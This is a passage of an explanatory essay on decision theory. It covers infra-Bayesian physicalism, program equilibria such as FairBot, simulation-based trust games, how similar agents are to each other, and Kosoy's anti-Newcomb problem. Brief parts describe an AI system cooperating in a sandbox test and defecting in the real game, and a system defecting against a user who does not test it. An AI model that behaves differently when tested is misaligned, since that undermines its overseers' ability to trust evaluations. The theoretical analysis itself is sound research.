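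In 2022, Kosoy told Filan that she had sketched a proof that this construction reproduces all the normal predictions of quantum mechanics. She expected only one copy of the agent to exist unless somebody did a very unusual experiment on it. The finished results differ from what she described. The original transform never excludes a history, so the highest probability that some version of the agent observes a given history is always 1. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* therefore studies the highest probability that no version observes it. That probability doesn't always equal the Copenhagen probability, and two versions of the agent with different histories can exist at once. Both differences occur even in a universe with two possible acts, two possible observations and a single time step.

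A weaker agreement does hold. The Copenhagen probability of an event sets upper and lower bounds on the highest probability that no version of the agent observes it. This highest probability is close to 1 if the event is very unlikely on the Copenhagen interpretation, and close to 0 if the event is very likely. Branches can also disappear, in the loose sense that a version of the agent may be more certain to exist at an early stage of a history than at the end of any continuation of that history.

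If the agent can always get from any state of its environment to any other, its choices agree in the long run with those made under the Copenhagen interpretation, and the lowest achievable average losses are the same. If an early result can trap the agent permanently, the choices may never come to agree. The infra-Bayesian agent is then more optimistic, because it typically gives more weight to branches with low losses.

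In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, the two approaches lead to different choices. A friend inside a sealed laboratory measures a particle and then acts, and Wigner measures the entire laboratory from outside. If the friend follows one of her possible policies, Wigner is certain to get a particular result. But a friend who thinks her own measurement collapsed the state would think either of two results was possible. If her loss depends on what Wigner sees, this belief can lead her to choose the wrong policy. The infra-Bayesian friend agrees with Wigner, because she chooses the policy that is best if the laboratory's state never collapsed.

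These results show that the transform gives sensible answers for a difficult physical theory, but they use the original version and still need checking for the non-monotonic one. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* also describes letting *s* be any function as concise but not "fully principled", because computational universes are assignments of outputs to programs and an arbitrary function ignores that structure. The results might still hold if this part of the definition changed.

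### Clocks, stones and thin air

The triviality arguments depend on freely chosen labels, which the bridge transform doesn't use. If the clock on the wall would read 12:02 whether the robot's program output "green" or "red", the clock gives no reason to think that the program is running. The bridge transform also handles the foreign calculator. A slip that always shows the opposite of a program's output depends on that output just as much as a slip that shows the output itself, so the program runs in both cases.

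All of this depends on Θ, which already contains the agent's beliefs about how the physical world would look under each program output. The transform allows a belief that the clock would have read 12:03 if the program had output "red". If the program outputs "green", no observation of the clock can count against that belief. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify such links between outputs and the physical world. Kosoy answered that the agent should start with a prior that allows every kind of link but favours simple ones, then narrow them down with evidence.

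This answer works well for a calculator. A short hypothesis can tie the display to the output of an addition program and account for thousands of sums, whereas a list of the displays would be very long. The short hypothesis also implies what the display would show if the program's output for 2 + 2 were 5. Functional decision theory lacks such a rule. But Kosoy and Appel hadn't defined their simplicity prior, and the US economy example is harmless only if that prior makes contrived links improbable enough to outweigh the amounts of money involved.

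Equivalent programs cause trouble again, because Γ lists the agent's program and a scrambled version of it separately. If a predictor runs the scrambled version, the agent can suppose that its own output changes while the predictor's stays the same, unless Θ excludes universes in which the two programs disagree. Once Θ excludes those universes, the transform treats the two programs as one, but the agent must first discover that the programs are equivalent.

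The treehouse divides the problem in a similar way. A patch of empty air is the same whatever P outputs, so it gives no evidence that P is running, and the test never adds a computer to it. The monks' house does vary with P's output. If the agent knows the theorem that links P and P′, its belief contains only universes in which the piles of stones change together, and the house stands in all of them. If it doesn't know the theorem, it must allow for universes in which the piles differ and the house falls. A fallen house is also a physical difference, so the transform still implies that P is running. But the robot judges each act by its worst case, which for pressing red is that the monks die.

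The transform also doesn't show where a program runs, because it gives one set α for the entire physical state. An agent that wants to know about the next room could let Φ describe only that room, but a screen there that shows which button the agent presses would then pass the test just as a twin would. This is useful for choosing a policy, since the screen and the twin both depend on the agent's output, but it's a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether the room contains another mind.

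Whether a program counts as running can also depend on the agent's beliefs. If an agent is certain of a mathematical fact, the transform implies that the universe has computed that fact. An agent that knows less mathematics may disagree. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the disagreement may be only apparent, because an agent that has learned the fact is part of the universe, and its memory is a physical record of the fact. They hoped to prove that such agents must come to agree, but left this as an open problem.

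### Proofs and gaps

Kosoy and Appel prove that the original transform exists for every belief about finite sets, and that dropping α from the result gives back the agent's initial belief. Applying the transform a second time, with the sets α in place of the physical states, adds nothing. They also prove that a more detailed description of the same world can only narrow down which programs run.

Another of their theorems covers ordinary decision problems, in which a fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment. It shows that each policy has the same expected loss after the problem is translated into the new framework. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment simulates the agent on histories that don't actually happen, which excludes many problems with predictors. If a predictor runs a selfish agent to see what it would do, the agent counts that run as a real experience,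 and its losses may no longer match the ordinary calculation. Kosoy and Appel expected that a non-selfish loss function could avoid this, but left the details for later.

Their proofs also require Γ and Φ to be finite, and even small examples are too large for direct calculation. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give 1,024 computational universes, which have 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets. Kosoy told Filan that the amount of computation needed to find a good policy depends on the prior, and that little is known about which priors make it feasible.

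In 2022, Kosoy had no proof that an agent of this kind would learn to do well in an unfamiliar universe. She expected at least a simple result: if a harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Three years later, the monotonicity principle was no longer an obstacle, but the framework still had no theory of learning, which is its largest gap. Without such a theory, nobody can say how an agent that starts with every possible link between programs and physics would find the right ones.

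## Must a copy run exactly the same algorithm?

A predictor's model of an agent may differ from the agent in a hundred small ways and still give the right forecast almost every time. An agent that counts only exact copies will ignore such a model and lose whatever depended on it. Looser standards let the agent find more of the systems that matter to its choice, but they also make it easier to mistake a stranger for a copy. From strictest to loosest, the main options are:

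| What the agent compares | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The texts of the two programs | Both texts | Misses a copy with one renamed variable |
| What it can prove about the other program | Both texts and a proof it can find | Misses programs too complicated to prove anything about |
| What the other program does in a test run | A version of the program it can run | Runs can be costly or never end |
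| Behaviour on the inputs that matter | Knowledge of which inputs those are | Agreement may not survive a different choice |
| Patterns learned from experience | Observations and a prior | Counts correlations that the choice doesn't affect |

### Programs that read each other's code

Comparison is simplest when all the code is visible. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models as players, defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by switching programs while the others keep theirs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

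In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program called CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also safe from exploitation, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate in return.

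Tennenholtz used comparisons of this kind to prove a general result, called a folk theorem. Program equilibria can give the players any payoffs that some combination of strategies would produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum is 1.

These equilibria are fragile because they depend on the programs' exact text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other. Open code also doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that if a pair of fixed acts is an equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always play those acts are a program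 equilibrium. Two programs that defect regardless of each other's code are therefore also an equilibrium.

A program can tolerate rewriting if it looks at what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Two such programs might seem to wait for each other forever, but Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, helps them here:

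1. Suppose that a proof exists that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program finds the proof and therefore cooperates.
3. So if the statement "both cooperate" has a proof, it is true, and the programs' formal system can prove this conditional.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that both cooperate.
5. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3.

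Cooper and colleagues mainly object that, in practice, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about an opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network. Even small programs were hard to analyse in a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a successor tournament instead gave programs a safe way to run their opponents.

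### Running the opponent

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result doesn't have to analyze the opponent's code. But if both players submit such a program, each run starts another and neither ever acts. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's action.

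When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has probability ε of being the last, so the length of the chain follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/ε runs, including the original one. If ε is 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and the chain exceeds 500 in fewer than 1% of cases. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the original program.

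How small must ε be? Suppose a player submits some other program, which defects against the ε-grounded FairBot with probability *q*. A defection against a cooperating opponent gains 2, since it earns 5 instead of 3. But the FairBot's test run also reveals a defection with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and its own defection then costs the player 3 if the player is cooperating. For small *q*, defecting doesn't pay if

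3(1 − ε) ≥ 2,

which means that ε can be at most 1/3. Larger values of *q* only make defection less attractive. So with these payoffs, an average of three runs is enough to sustain cooperation. The price of a large ε is that the program sometimes cooperates with an opponent that always defects. Its average payoff against such an opponent is 1 − ε instead of 1.

Programs built on different principles can also recognise each other's cooperation. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate and form an equilibrium. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates immediately or does what the proof-based one does, so it cooperates if the proof-based one does. The proof-based FairBot needs this conditional for the argument from Löb's theorem. Neither program checks whether the other runs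 the same algorithm.

Running the opponent also avoids the undecidable question of whether two programs always give the same output, because only the opponent's behaviour in this game matters. Cooper and colleagues note that the method treats opponents that act the same way identically, however they are written. But it requires an opponent that can't distinguish a test run from the real game, since one that could would cooperate in the test and then defect.

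### Three players and shared randomness

With three players, a program has two opponents to run, so each run starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones. That average is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues compare the growing number of runs to a hydra. With ε at 0.1, the runs have only a 1/9 chance of dying out, and otherwise they multiply forever.

Running one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help. If the program sees player 2 defect in a test run, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

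Cooper and colleagues' solution is for each program to decide in advance how deep its simulations will go:

1. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, it acts immediately.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, several times. It gives them the same sequence with between 1 and *T* numbers removed from the front, so that they find smaller counts.
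4. It treats the results as the history of a game with *T* past rounds, and applies a policy to that history, such as "cooperate unless somebody has defected".

The runs are never nested more than *T* deep, so they always end. The same simulations recur many times, and unless the program reuses their results, the average running time is infinite when ε is small. Storing each result makes the average manageable.

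If all the programs read the same random sequence, Cooper and colleagues prove nearly the whole folk theorem. Every set of achievable payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the guaranteed minimum is possible in equilibrium. Without a shared sequence, some of these payoffs are impossible in equilibrium, as in a game with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can limit a defector to 9, but only if both hire lawyers.

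Suppose the first pirate's program defects in three quarters of cases, in a pattern that stays fixed throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each of the others then detects the defection at most three quarters of the time. They draw their random numbers separately, so both detect it at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average if they respond by hiring lawyers, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Either is better than the 10 from full cooperation, so full cooperation isn't stable.

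Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions about when programs halt, no program that learns about its opponents only by running them can do better here. Programs that compare program texts can sustain full cooperation in the same game. Under a looser standard, identical programs therefore lose some forms of cooperation.

### When a test run costs something

An agent that searches its world model must also consider the resources each test uses. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice must decide whether to let an AI system from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses all her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains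 or loses anything. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect, so she walks away.

Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox and learn what it will do, and that the system can't react to being tested. A new equilibrium appears, in which both players randomise:

- Bobble's system defects with probability 0.07. Trusting it blindly then exposes Alice to an average loss of 0.07 × $100,000, which is exactly the price of the test.
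- Alice tests with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Defecting then earns Bobble an average of $150,000/6, which is the same $25,000 as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice tests at the same rate, 5/6, at any price between zero and $20,000, because that rate leaves Bobble indifferent. A change in price instead affects how often Bobble's system defects. The original equilibrium, in which Alice walks away, also remains.

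Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation helps only the player who simulates. In other games, it can harm both players if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's ability to keep something private.

The same weighing applies to a search for copies. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma has credence *r* that its opponent is a copy, and that any other opponent would defect. Without a test, the agent gets an average of 3*r* by cooperating or 1 by defecting. With a perfect test, it gets 3 against a copy and 1 against anyone else, for an average of 1 + 2*r*. The test is therefore worth 2*r* if *r* is below 1/3 and 1 − *r* if it is above. The most it can be worth is 2/3 of a point, so the agent shouldn't give up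 more than that to find out whether its opponent is a copy.

### Sharing part of an algorithm

In everyday cases, nobody can read or run the other player's program, and the two players differ in most respects. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* allows an agent to act on a match in only part of their behaviour. Two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to an insultingly low offer and differ in everything else. For the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs to know only that both players will cooperate or both will defect. It can test for such a match by trying many relevant inputs and looking for one to which the two players respond differently.

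Soares makes a similar distinction between a whole person and the procedure that person uses for a simple problem. Suppose two people play a stag hunt, in which they do best by hunting a stag together but can each hunt hares alone instead. They may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, although their minds have little else in common. If each were asked to draw something that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical drawings, their drawings would almost certainly differ, because the choice depends on memories and tastes they don't share. Likewise, a predictor might know that someone will take one box without knowing what that person would draw.

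On this view, the procedure the hunters share determines what both of them do, and neither controls the other. Whether a system contains a copy therefore depends on which decision is being made, and an agent can improve its chances by basing a decision on simple considerations that others are also likely to use.

It is still hard to say whether the shared procedure includes what each person knows or takes that knowledge as input. One reader of Soares's argument suggested that players could deliberately build a common procedure from whatever they both know about each other, and then each let it influence their choice. They would be constructing a copy instead of searching for one, but they would need some common knowledge to begin with.

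Strategies written in ordinary language make such overlaps easier to see. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in prose and a language model applies them. The model can recognise that two strategies have similar clauses about when to cooperate, even if they have no sentence in common. Renaming a variable would not affect this comparison, but the model could get it wrong by misreading a strategy.

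Another reader asked Soares about an opponent whose algorithm is entirely different from the agent's but gives the same output with probability 0.9. As with the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, cooperating earns more on average if this figure holds whatever the agent does. One reply was that functional decision theory (FDT) is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic" because an opponent's inner workings don't matter once the agent knows how the opponent would act in each case. The reader answered that subjunctive dependence, as FDT defines it, doesn't seem to cover two algorithms that happen to agree.

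The calculation for uncertain copies may also work for such cases if *r* is the probability that the opponent's act would change along with the agent's, instead of the probability that the opponent is an exact copy. With the usual payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile once *r* exceeds a threshold between 1/3 and 1/2. But an agreement rate of 0.9 isn't enough to determine *r*. If both players cooperate 95% of the time for unrelated reasons, they agree more than 90% of the time even though *r* is zero.

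### Predictors that run something else

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises a related problem. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice in Newcomb's problem don't involve running the player's algorithm. The predictor might ask only where the player comes from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It might also know how the player behaved before, or have painted the transparent box in the player's favourite colour. A method only slightly better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem.

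On the most natural reading, FDT treats these forecasts as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation. People who favour taking one box usually do so because of the predictor's record, not how the predictor achieved it. If FDT recommends one box only when the predictor runs the right kind of program, it conflicts with their view in the great majority of cases.

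Abram Demski is sympathetic to this objection and agrees that FDT seems to take both boxes more often than he would like. He thinks a future account of what would happen if an agent's algorithm gave a different output needs to solve this problem. He says researchers can deal with strong predictors first and then look for ways to extend the result to weaker ones. But he doubts that an agent should take one box against a predictor as crude as the one who asks about nationality. He suggests that some problems are Newcomb problems for evidential decision theory (EDT) but not for FDT.

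He adds that there may be a reason for the difference between nations. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they choose. A Scot whose choice comes from that tale could suppose that if they chose differently, the other readers would too. This might slightly shift the national average, which the predictor relies on. With the usual sums in the boxes, taking one box is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. Demski warns that the fairy tale might not be enough to change the forecast.

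FDT's defenders had already accepted part of MacAskill's conclusion. Levinstein and Soares say that a blue-eyed agent should take both boxes if the predictor looks only at eye colour, and the same reasoning applies if it looks only at nationality. So the Scottish example doesn't show that FDT is inconsistent, but it does show a limit to the theory's reach, because in a world of crude predictors FDT would usually give the same advice as causal decision theory (CDT).

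### Can a tiny change reverse the advice?

MacAskill's other objection concerns the boundary between a correlation and a prediction. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the condition gradually becomes more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor that reasons about the player, FDT must at some point switch to recommending one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference.

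He also describes a version in which another agent inspects the condition and puts in the money accordingly. He presumes that FDT would then recommend taking one box, and asks why it should matter that the same influence passes through an agent. A defender of FDT can answer this version more easily than the gradual one, by denying that it matters. An agent that reads a physical condition is no different from one that reads an eye colour, so FDT still recommends taking both boxes.

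Demski replies that every theory based on expected value has sharp switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. The act CDT recommends also changes at some point as an agent becomes less certain about what causes what.

This answers MacAskill only if dependence comes in degrees. Let δ be the amount by which taking one box raises the probability that the opaque box is full. The advantage of taking one box is then

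$1,000,000 × δ − $1,000.

If δ rises smoothly as the predictor improves, the advice changes when δ is 0.001, where the two choices are equally good, so the switch is harmless. But if a system either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, and δ jumps from 0 to 0.98 at the boundary, then one small change moves the advantage from −$1,000 to $979,000. An agent that is unsure where the boundary lies will still change its mind gradually, but the objection is about what the agent ought to do given all the facts. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a strict standard for copies than to a graded one.

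*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the advice changes along the way, and even that it changes back:

| How the predictor works | Advice |
|---|---|
| Looks only at nationality | Take both boxes |
| Relies on a shrewd but limited sense of character | Usually take both |
| Simulates the agent | Take one box |
| Simulates an agent that can tell when it is in a simulation | Take one if simulated, both if real |

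Each change in the table follows from what the agent can influence. In the last row, the agent's outputs in the two places no longer match, and that match was the reason to take one box. By the same reasoning, a Scot who keeps taking one box against the first predictor overestimates that predictor's insight.

### One Claude and the next

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog asks whether, if an agent's algorithm had a different output, its brother's algorithm would too, or an almost exact copy's. Bentham's Bulldog also asks this about Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, two versions of Anthropic's language model that are different mathematical functions. To apply FDT, an agent would have to know how one function would differ if another had an output that it can't have, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that such questions have answers.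 Since real predictors rarely run an exact simulation, Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no recommendation even in Newcomb's problem.

The obvious remedy, asking how likely the second system is to choose an act given that the first one does, brings back the correlations that FDT is meant to ignore. If a gene makes people take both boxes and the predictor tests for the gene, then learning that one's algorithm takes one box is evidence that one lacks the gene, so FDT would recommend taking one box, as EDT does.

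Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help either. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks who has a certain lesion, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. The lesion does no direct harm. Not smoking would be evidence that the algorithm hadn't damaged your health, but it wouldn't improve anybody's health. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on irrelevant resemblances, such as telling the same jokes, or on mere correlation between outputs, and sees no plausible candidate.

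Several answers rely on ways to show that two programs are equivalent. One reader imagined twins written in programming languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. One twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. An agent can prove that translating between the languages never changes a program's behaviour, and that swapping the colours throughout its reasoning leaves every step valid. It can then infer that both twins will make the same choice. Another reader recommended Chalmers's definition of what it takes to run a program. These answers work for disguised copies, and they show that FDT can apply to some programs whose text differs. But they don't cover successive versions of Claude or two brothers, because no translation turns one into the other.

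*Pragmatic FDT*, a reply to the essay, would treat the question about the two Claude versions as one about particular decisions. Someone could give both models many variants of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs and see whether they switch from cooperation to defection at the same points. Switching at the same points would be better evidence than a long record of cooperation, which both models might produce only because their developers trained them to be agreeable.

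Such a test can make the agent confident that the models respond alike to the same considerations, but it can't show what the second model would do if the first gave a different output to exactly the same question. *Pragmatic FDT* has the agent assume that a well-tested match would still hold in that case. This is reasonable guidance for someone who has to choose, but it doesn't provide the general measure sought in the essay.

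### Learning who is similar

Meulemans and colleagues let correlations count, which Bentham's Bulldog says FDT can't do. Their agents learn how similar other agents are to them by predicting everything that happens, including their own actions. They don't need anyone's source code or a similarity score. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a complete universe that contains the agent and everyone else.

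The agent starts with a weight for each universe. When it considers an act, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the universe gave to that act, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The agent's own act therefore serves as evidence about which universe it is in. Here is an example with four possible universes:

| Universe | Initial weight | Weight if the agent cooperates | Weight if the agent defects |
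|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the usual payoffs, the agent expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates. A CDT agent doesn't treat its own act as evidence of what the opponent will do, so it puts the chance that the opponent cooperates at 50% either way and defects.

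Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by how much information an agent's policy carries about its environment, which includes the other agents. They argue that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will expect some similarity from the start. Suppose a program takes 1,000 bits to describe. A universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000 bits to describe, but a universe that runs one program twice may take only a few more than 1,000. A Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description, strongly favours the second universe before any evidence comes in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

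A preference for simpler universes matters because an agent that has cooperated for a long time has never seen what happens when it defects. Suppose it considers defecting now. In one kind of universe, the players share a program that is about to switch to defection, so the agent would get 1. In another, only the agent switches, and it would get 5. If the agent gives these universes weights *a* and *b*, it expects (*a* + 5*b*)/(*a* + *b*) from defecting, which is less than the 3 it expects from cooperating only if *a* is greater than *b*. A universe in which one shared program changes may be simpler than one with an exception for a single player, and if so, a preference for simplicity supports cooperation.

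Their other main results depend on two assumptions. The agent must give every possible history some probability, so that it can reason about acts it will never take. It must also give some initial weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. Under these assumptions, they prove the following:

- The agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents are also learning.
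- Agents of this kind come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each one does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.
- Under further conditions, they approach an equilibrium based on the actual similarities between them.

The grain of truth is difficult to guarantee when agents model one another. If one agent adds the other's policy to its list of hypotheses, its own policy may change. The other agent then has to revise its list, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by proving that some predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Like AIXI, the predictor is a theoretical ideal that no one could run in full.

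Two exact copies that know they are copies can cooperate in a subjective equilibrium, whereas standard game theory requires both to defect. Partial similarity can also support cooperation. But a subjective equilibrium can rest on a mistake, because an agent can predict everything that actually happens and still wrongly expect the machine that always prints "cooperate" to defect if the agent does.

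The framework also drops MacAskill's distinction between predictions and mere correlations. Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on EDT partly because it allows more cooperation, and partly because current AI models also learn conditional probabilities. They don't use FDT because they consider it hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions. Their agents can therefore respond to any degree of similarity, but they also respond to shared genes and other common causes. In XOR Blackmail, such an agent would pay, as EDT recommends.

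## Should an agent identify itself by its source code?

An agent needs a description of itself to compare itself with other systems, even loosely. In updateless decision theory (UDT), that description is the agent's source code, which the agent obtains by quining. Code is exact, so the agent can prove theorems about it without knowing where in the world program it runs.

An agent that identifies itself by its source code must count anything with the same code as itself, whatever its origin. Suppose a Game of Life grid starts from a simple pattern and, after a very long time, evolves a structure that is logically equivalent to the agent's code. The structure shares no history with the agent, but a UDT agent would treat the structure's output as its own decision. People who build an AI system know where it is, for instance inside a particular robot. In 2015, Vanessa Kosoy asked why they should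 let it consider itself to be something else just because the other thing has the same code.

### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy's example changes one detail of Newcomb's problem. The predictor simulates a standard UDT agent in place of the player, whoever the player is, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if that agent takes only the opaque box. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, an earlier forum post, describes the same game for timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of functional decision theory.

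A UDT player recognises its own code in the predictor, so it reasons as it would in the ordinary problem. If it takes both boxes, so does the simulated agent, and the player gets $1,000, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A player that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. *Problematic Problems for TDT* points out that the difference could be much larger, because the transparent box could hold any amount up to $1,000,000, and other players could then win up to twice as much as the UDT player.

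A UDT agent that expected this game would want to rewrite itself beforehand. The predictor would still simulate the original code, which takes one box, while the rewritten agent could take both. UDT evaluates whole policies, and the policy "rewrite yourself when you can, but take one box if you still have this code" earns $1,000 more than never rewriting. UDT therefore recommends abandoning itself, which is awkward because part of the appeal of such theories was that agents following them would never need to rewrite themselves.

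### Asking what the maker should have built

Kosoy concluded that source code contains too little information to identify an agent, and that the agent should also identify itself by its origin. She calls the agent the successor and whatever produced it the precursor. The precursor could be a programmer, or the agent itself before its latest rewrite. The successor works out which program would have been best for the precursor to produce, and then does what that program would do.

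In the formulas, A is the successor, P is a program that represents the precursor and outputs a successor, and U is a world program that outputs a utility. Ordinary UDT responds to an input *i* like this:

```
A(i) = f*(i), where f* is the policy f that maximises
       E[ U() | A(j) = f(j) for every input j ]
```

E is an expected value under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations that the agent lacks the resources to finish. The A inside the brackets is the agent's own code, so the formula needs quining. Kosoy's variants replace the condition after the vertical bar:

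| What the agent supposes | Condition | Needs quining |
|---|---|---|
| The precursor's program follows policy *f* | P()(*j*) = *f*(*j*) for every *j* | no |
| The precursor produced a lookup table for *f* | P() = LUT(*f*) | no |
| The precursor produced a program π that starts after a delay T₁ | P() = S_T₁(π) | no |
| The precursor's program begins with "on input *i*, output *o*" | P() ∈ F(*i*, *o*) | no |
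| The precursor produced the agent's own code with that line added | P() = F̂(*i*, *o*)(A) | yes |

In the anti-Newcomb problem, the successor takes both boxes because supposing that the precursor had built a different player doesn't change what the simulated UDT agent does. If the predictor instead simulates whatever the precursor built, that supposition also changes the forecast, so the successor takes one box, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

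The variant that supposes only a policy can fail if the predictor simulates an agent using this same formula. The successor may suspect that its precursor produced such an agent. Supposing that the precursor's program takes one box then becomes evidence that the simulated agent does too, and the successor may take one box after all. A lookup table avoids this because it involves no reasoning, so its answers give no evidence about how other agents reason. But the table needs a row for every possible input, so it is usually far too long to be practical.

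Ordinary programs are shorter than tables, but the best program might use the formula, which could start an endless loop. Kosoy therefore sets a time limit. The successor spends time T₁ choosing a program π and the rest of its time running it. It supposes that the precursor built a program with the same delay. This wastes time, because the successor ignores its actual input while it chooses.

An agent can save that time by choosing an output only for the input it received. In its simplest form, this variant ignores what the agent would do on other inputs, so it fails on many problems that UDT solves. The last variant uses quining again so that the agent, when run on one input, takes into account its runs on other inputs.

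All five variants require a formal model of the precursor, which is unrealistic if the precursor is a human programmer. Kosoy planned to replace the programmer with an average over all theories of physics that contain a given description of the AI's hardware, with more weight on simpler theories.

### Can every theory be singled out?

Several readers objected that for any algorithm, someone can design a problem that defeats it. One imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any machine that starts running a particular program. Kosoy replied that in such a world the payoff depends on the program itself. She wanted a theory that does well on decision-determined problems, where the payoff depends only on what the agent decides. The anti-Newcomb problem is one of these, because the predictor never examines how the player reasons.

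In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, one commenter still considered the game unfair, because a TDT player can't rule out being the simulated agent, while every other player can. Another commenter described a version that treats the theories more equally. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. The CDT agent takes both boxes whether it is simulated or playing, so its average payoff is ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000 = $501,000. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, which is less than the CDT agent gets. One-boxing is still its best choice, because if it took both boxes, the opaque box would always be empty and it would get $1,000.

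What if the predictor simulates an agent that follows Kosoy's own theory? She uses the name XDT for the correct theory, whatever it turns out to be. A precursor that decides what kind of player to build then faces these payoffs:

| Simulated XDT agent | Precursor builds a one-boxer | Precursor builds a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both | $0 | $1,000 |

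A two-boxer earns $1,000 more in either row, so Kosoy says that XDT takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. A commenter objected that XDT could take one box, since the simulated agent would then do the same and the player would get $1,000,000. Kosoy answered that the correct algorithm is the one that a rational precursor should build. Taking one box fails that standard because the precursor would gain $1,000 by building a different algorithm. But the standard also costs XDT players $999,000, which is hard to accept because XDT was meant to fix a loss of only $1,000.

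Kosoy conceded that a predictor could defeat any deterministic theory, for example by simulating XDT and penalising every player that makes the same choice as the simulation. She suggested giving XDT a source of random bits. If it chooses each of *n* acts with equal probability, every player matches the simulation with probability 1/*n*, so no rival does better.

This remedy fails in a second game from *Problematic Problems for TDT*. The predictor works out how likely a TDT agent is to take each of ten boxes, and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, it uses the one with the lowest number. Players may take only one box. A TDT agent does best by choosing at random, which gives it a 10% chance of winning. Everyone else knows that the money is in box 1. The predictor could do the same to any theory, including one based on origins, because at least one of the ten boxes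 always has a 10% or lower chance of being taken.

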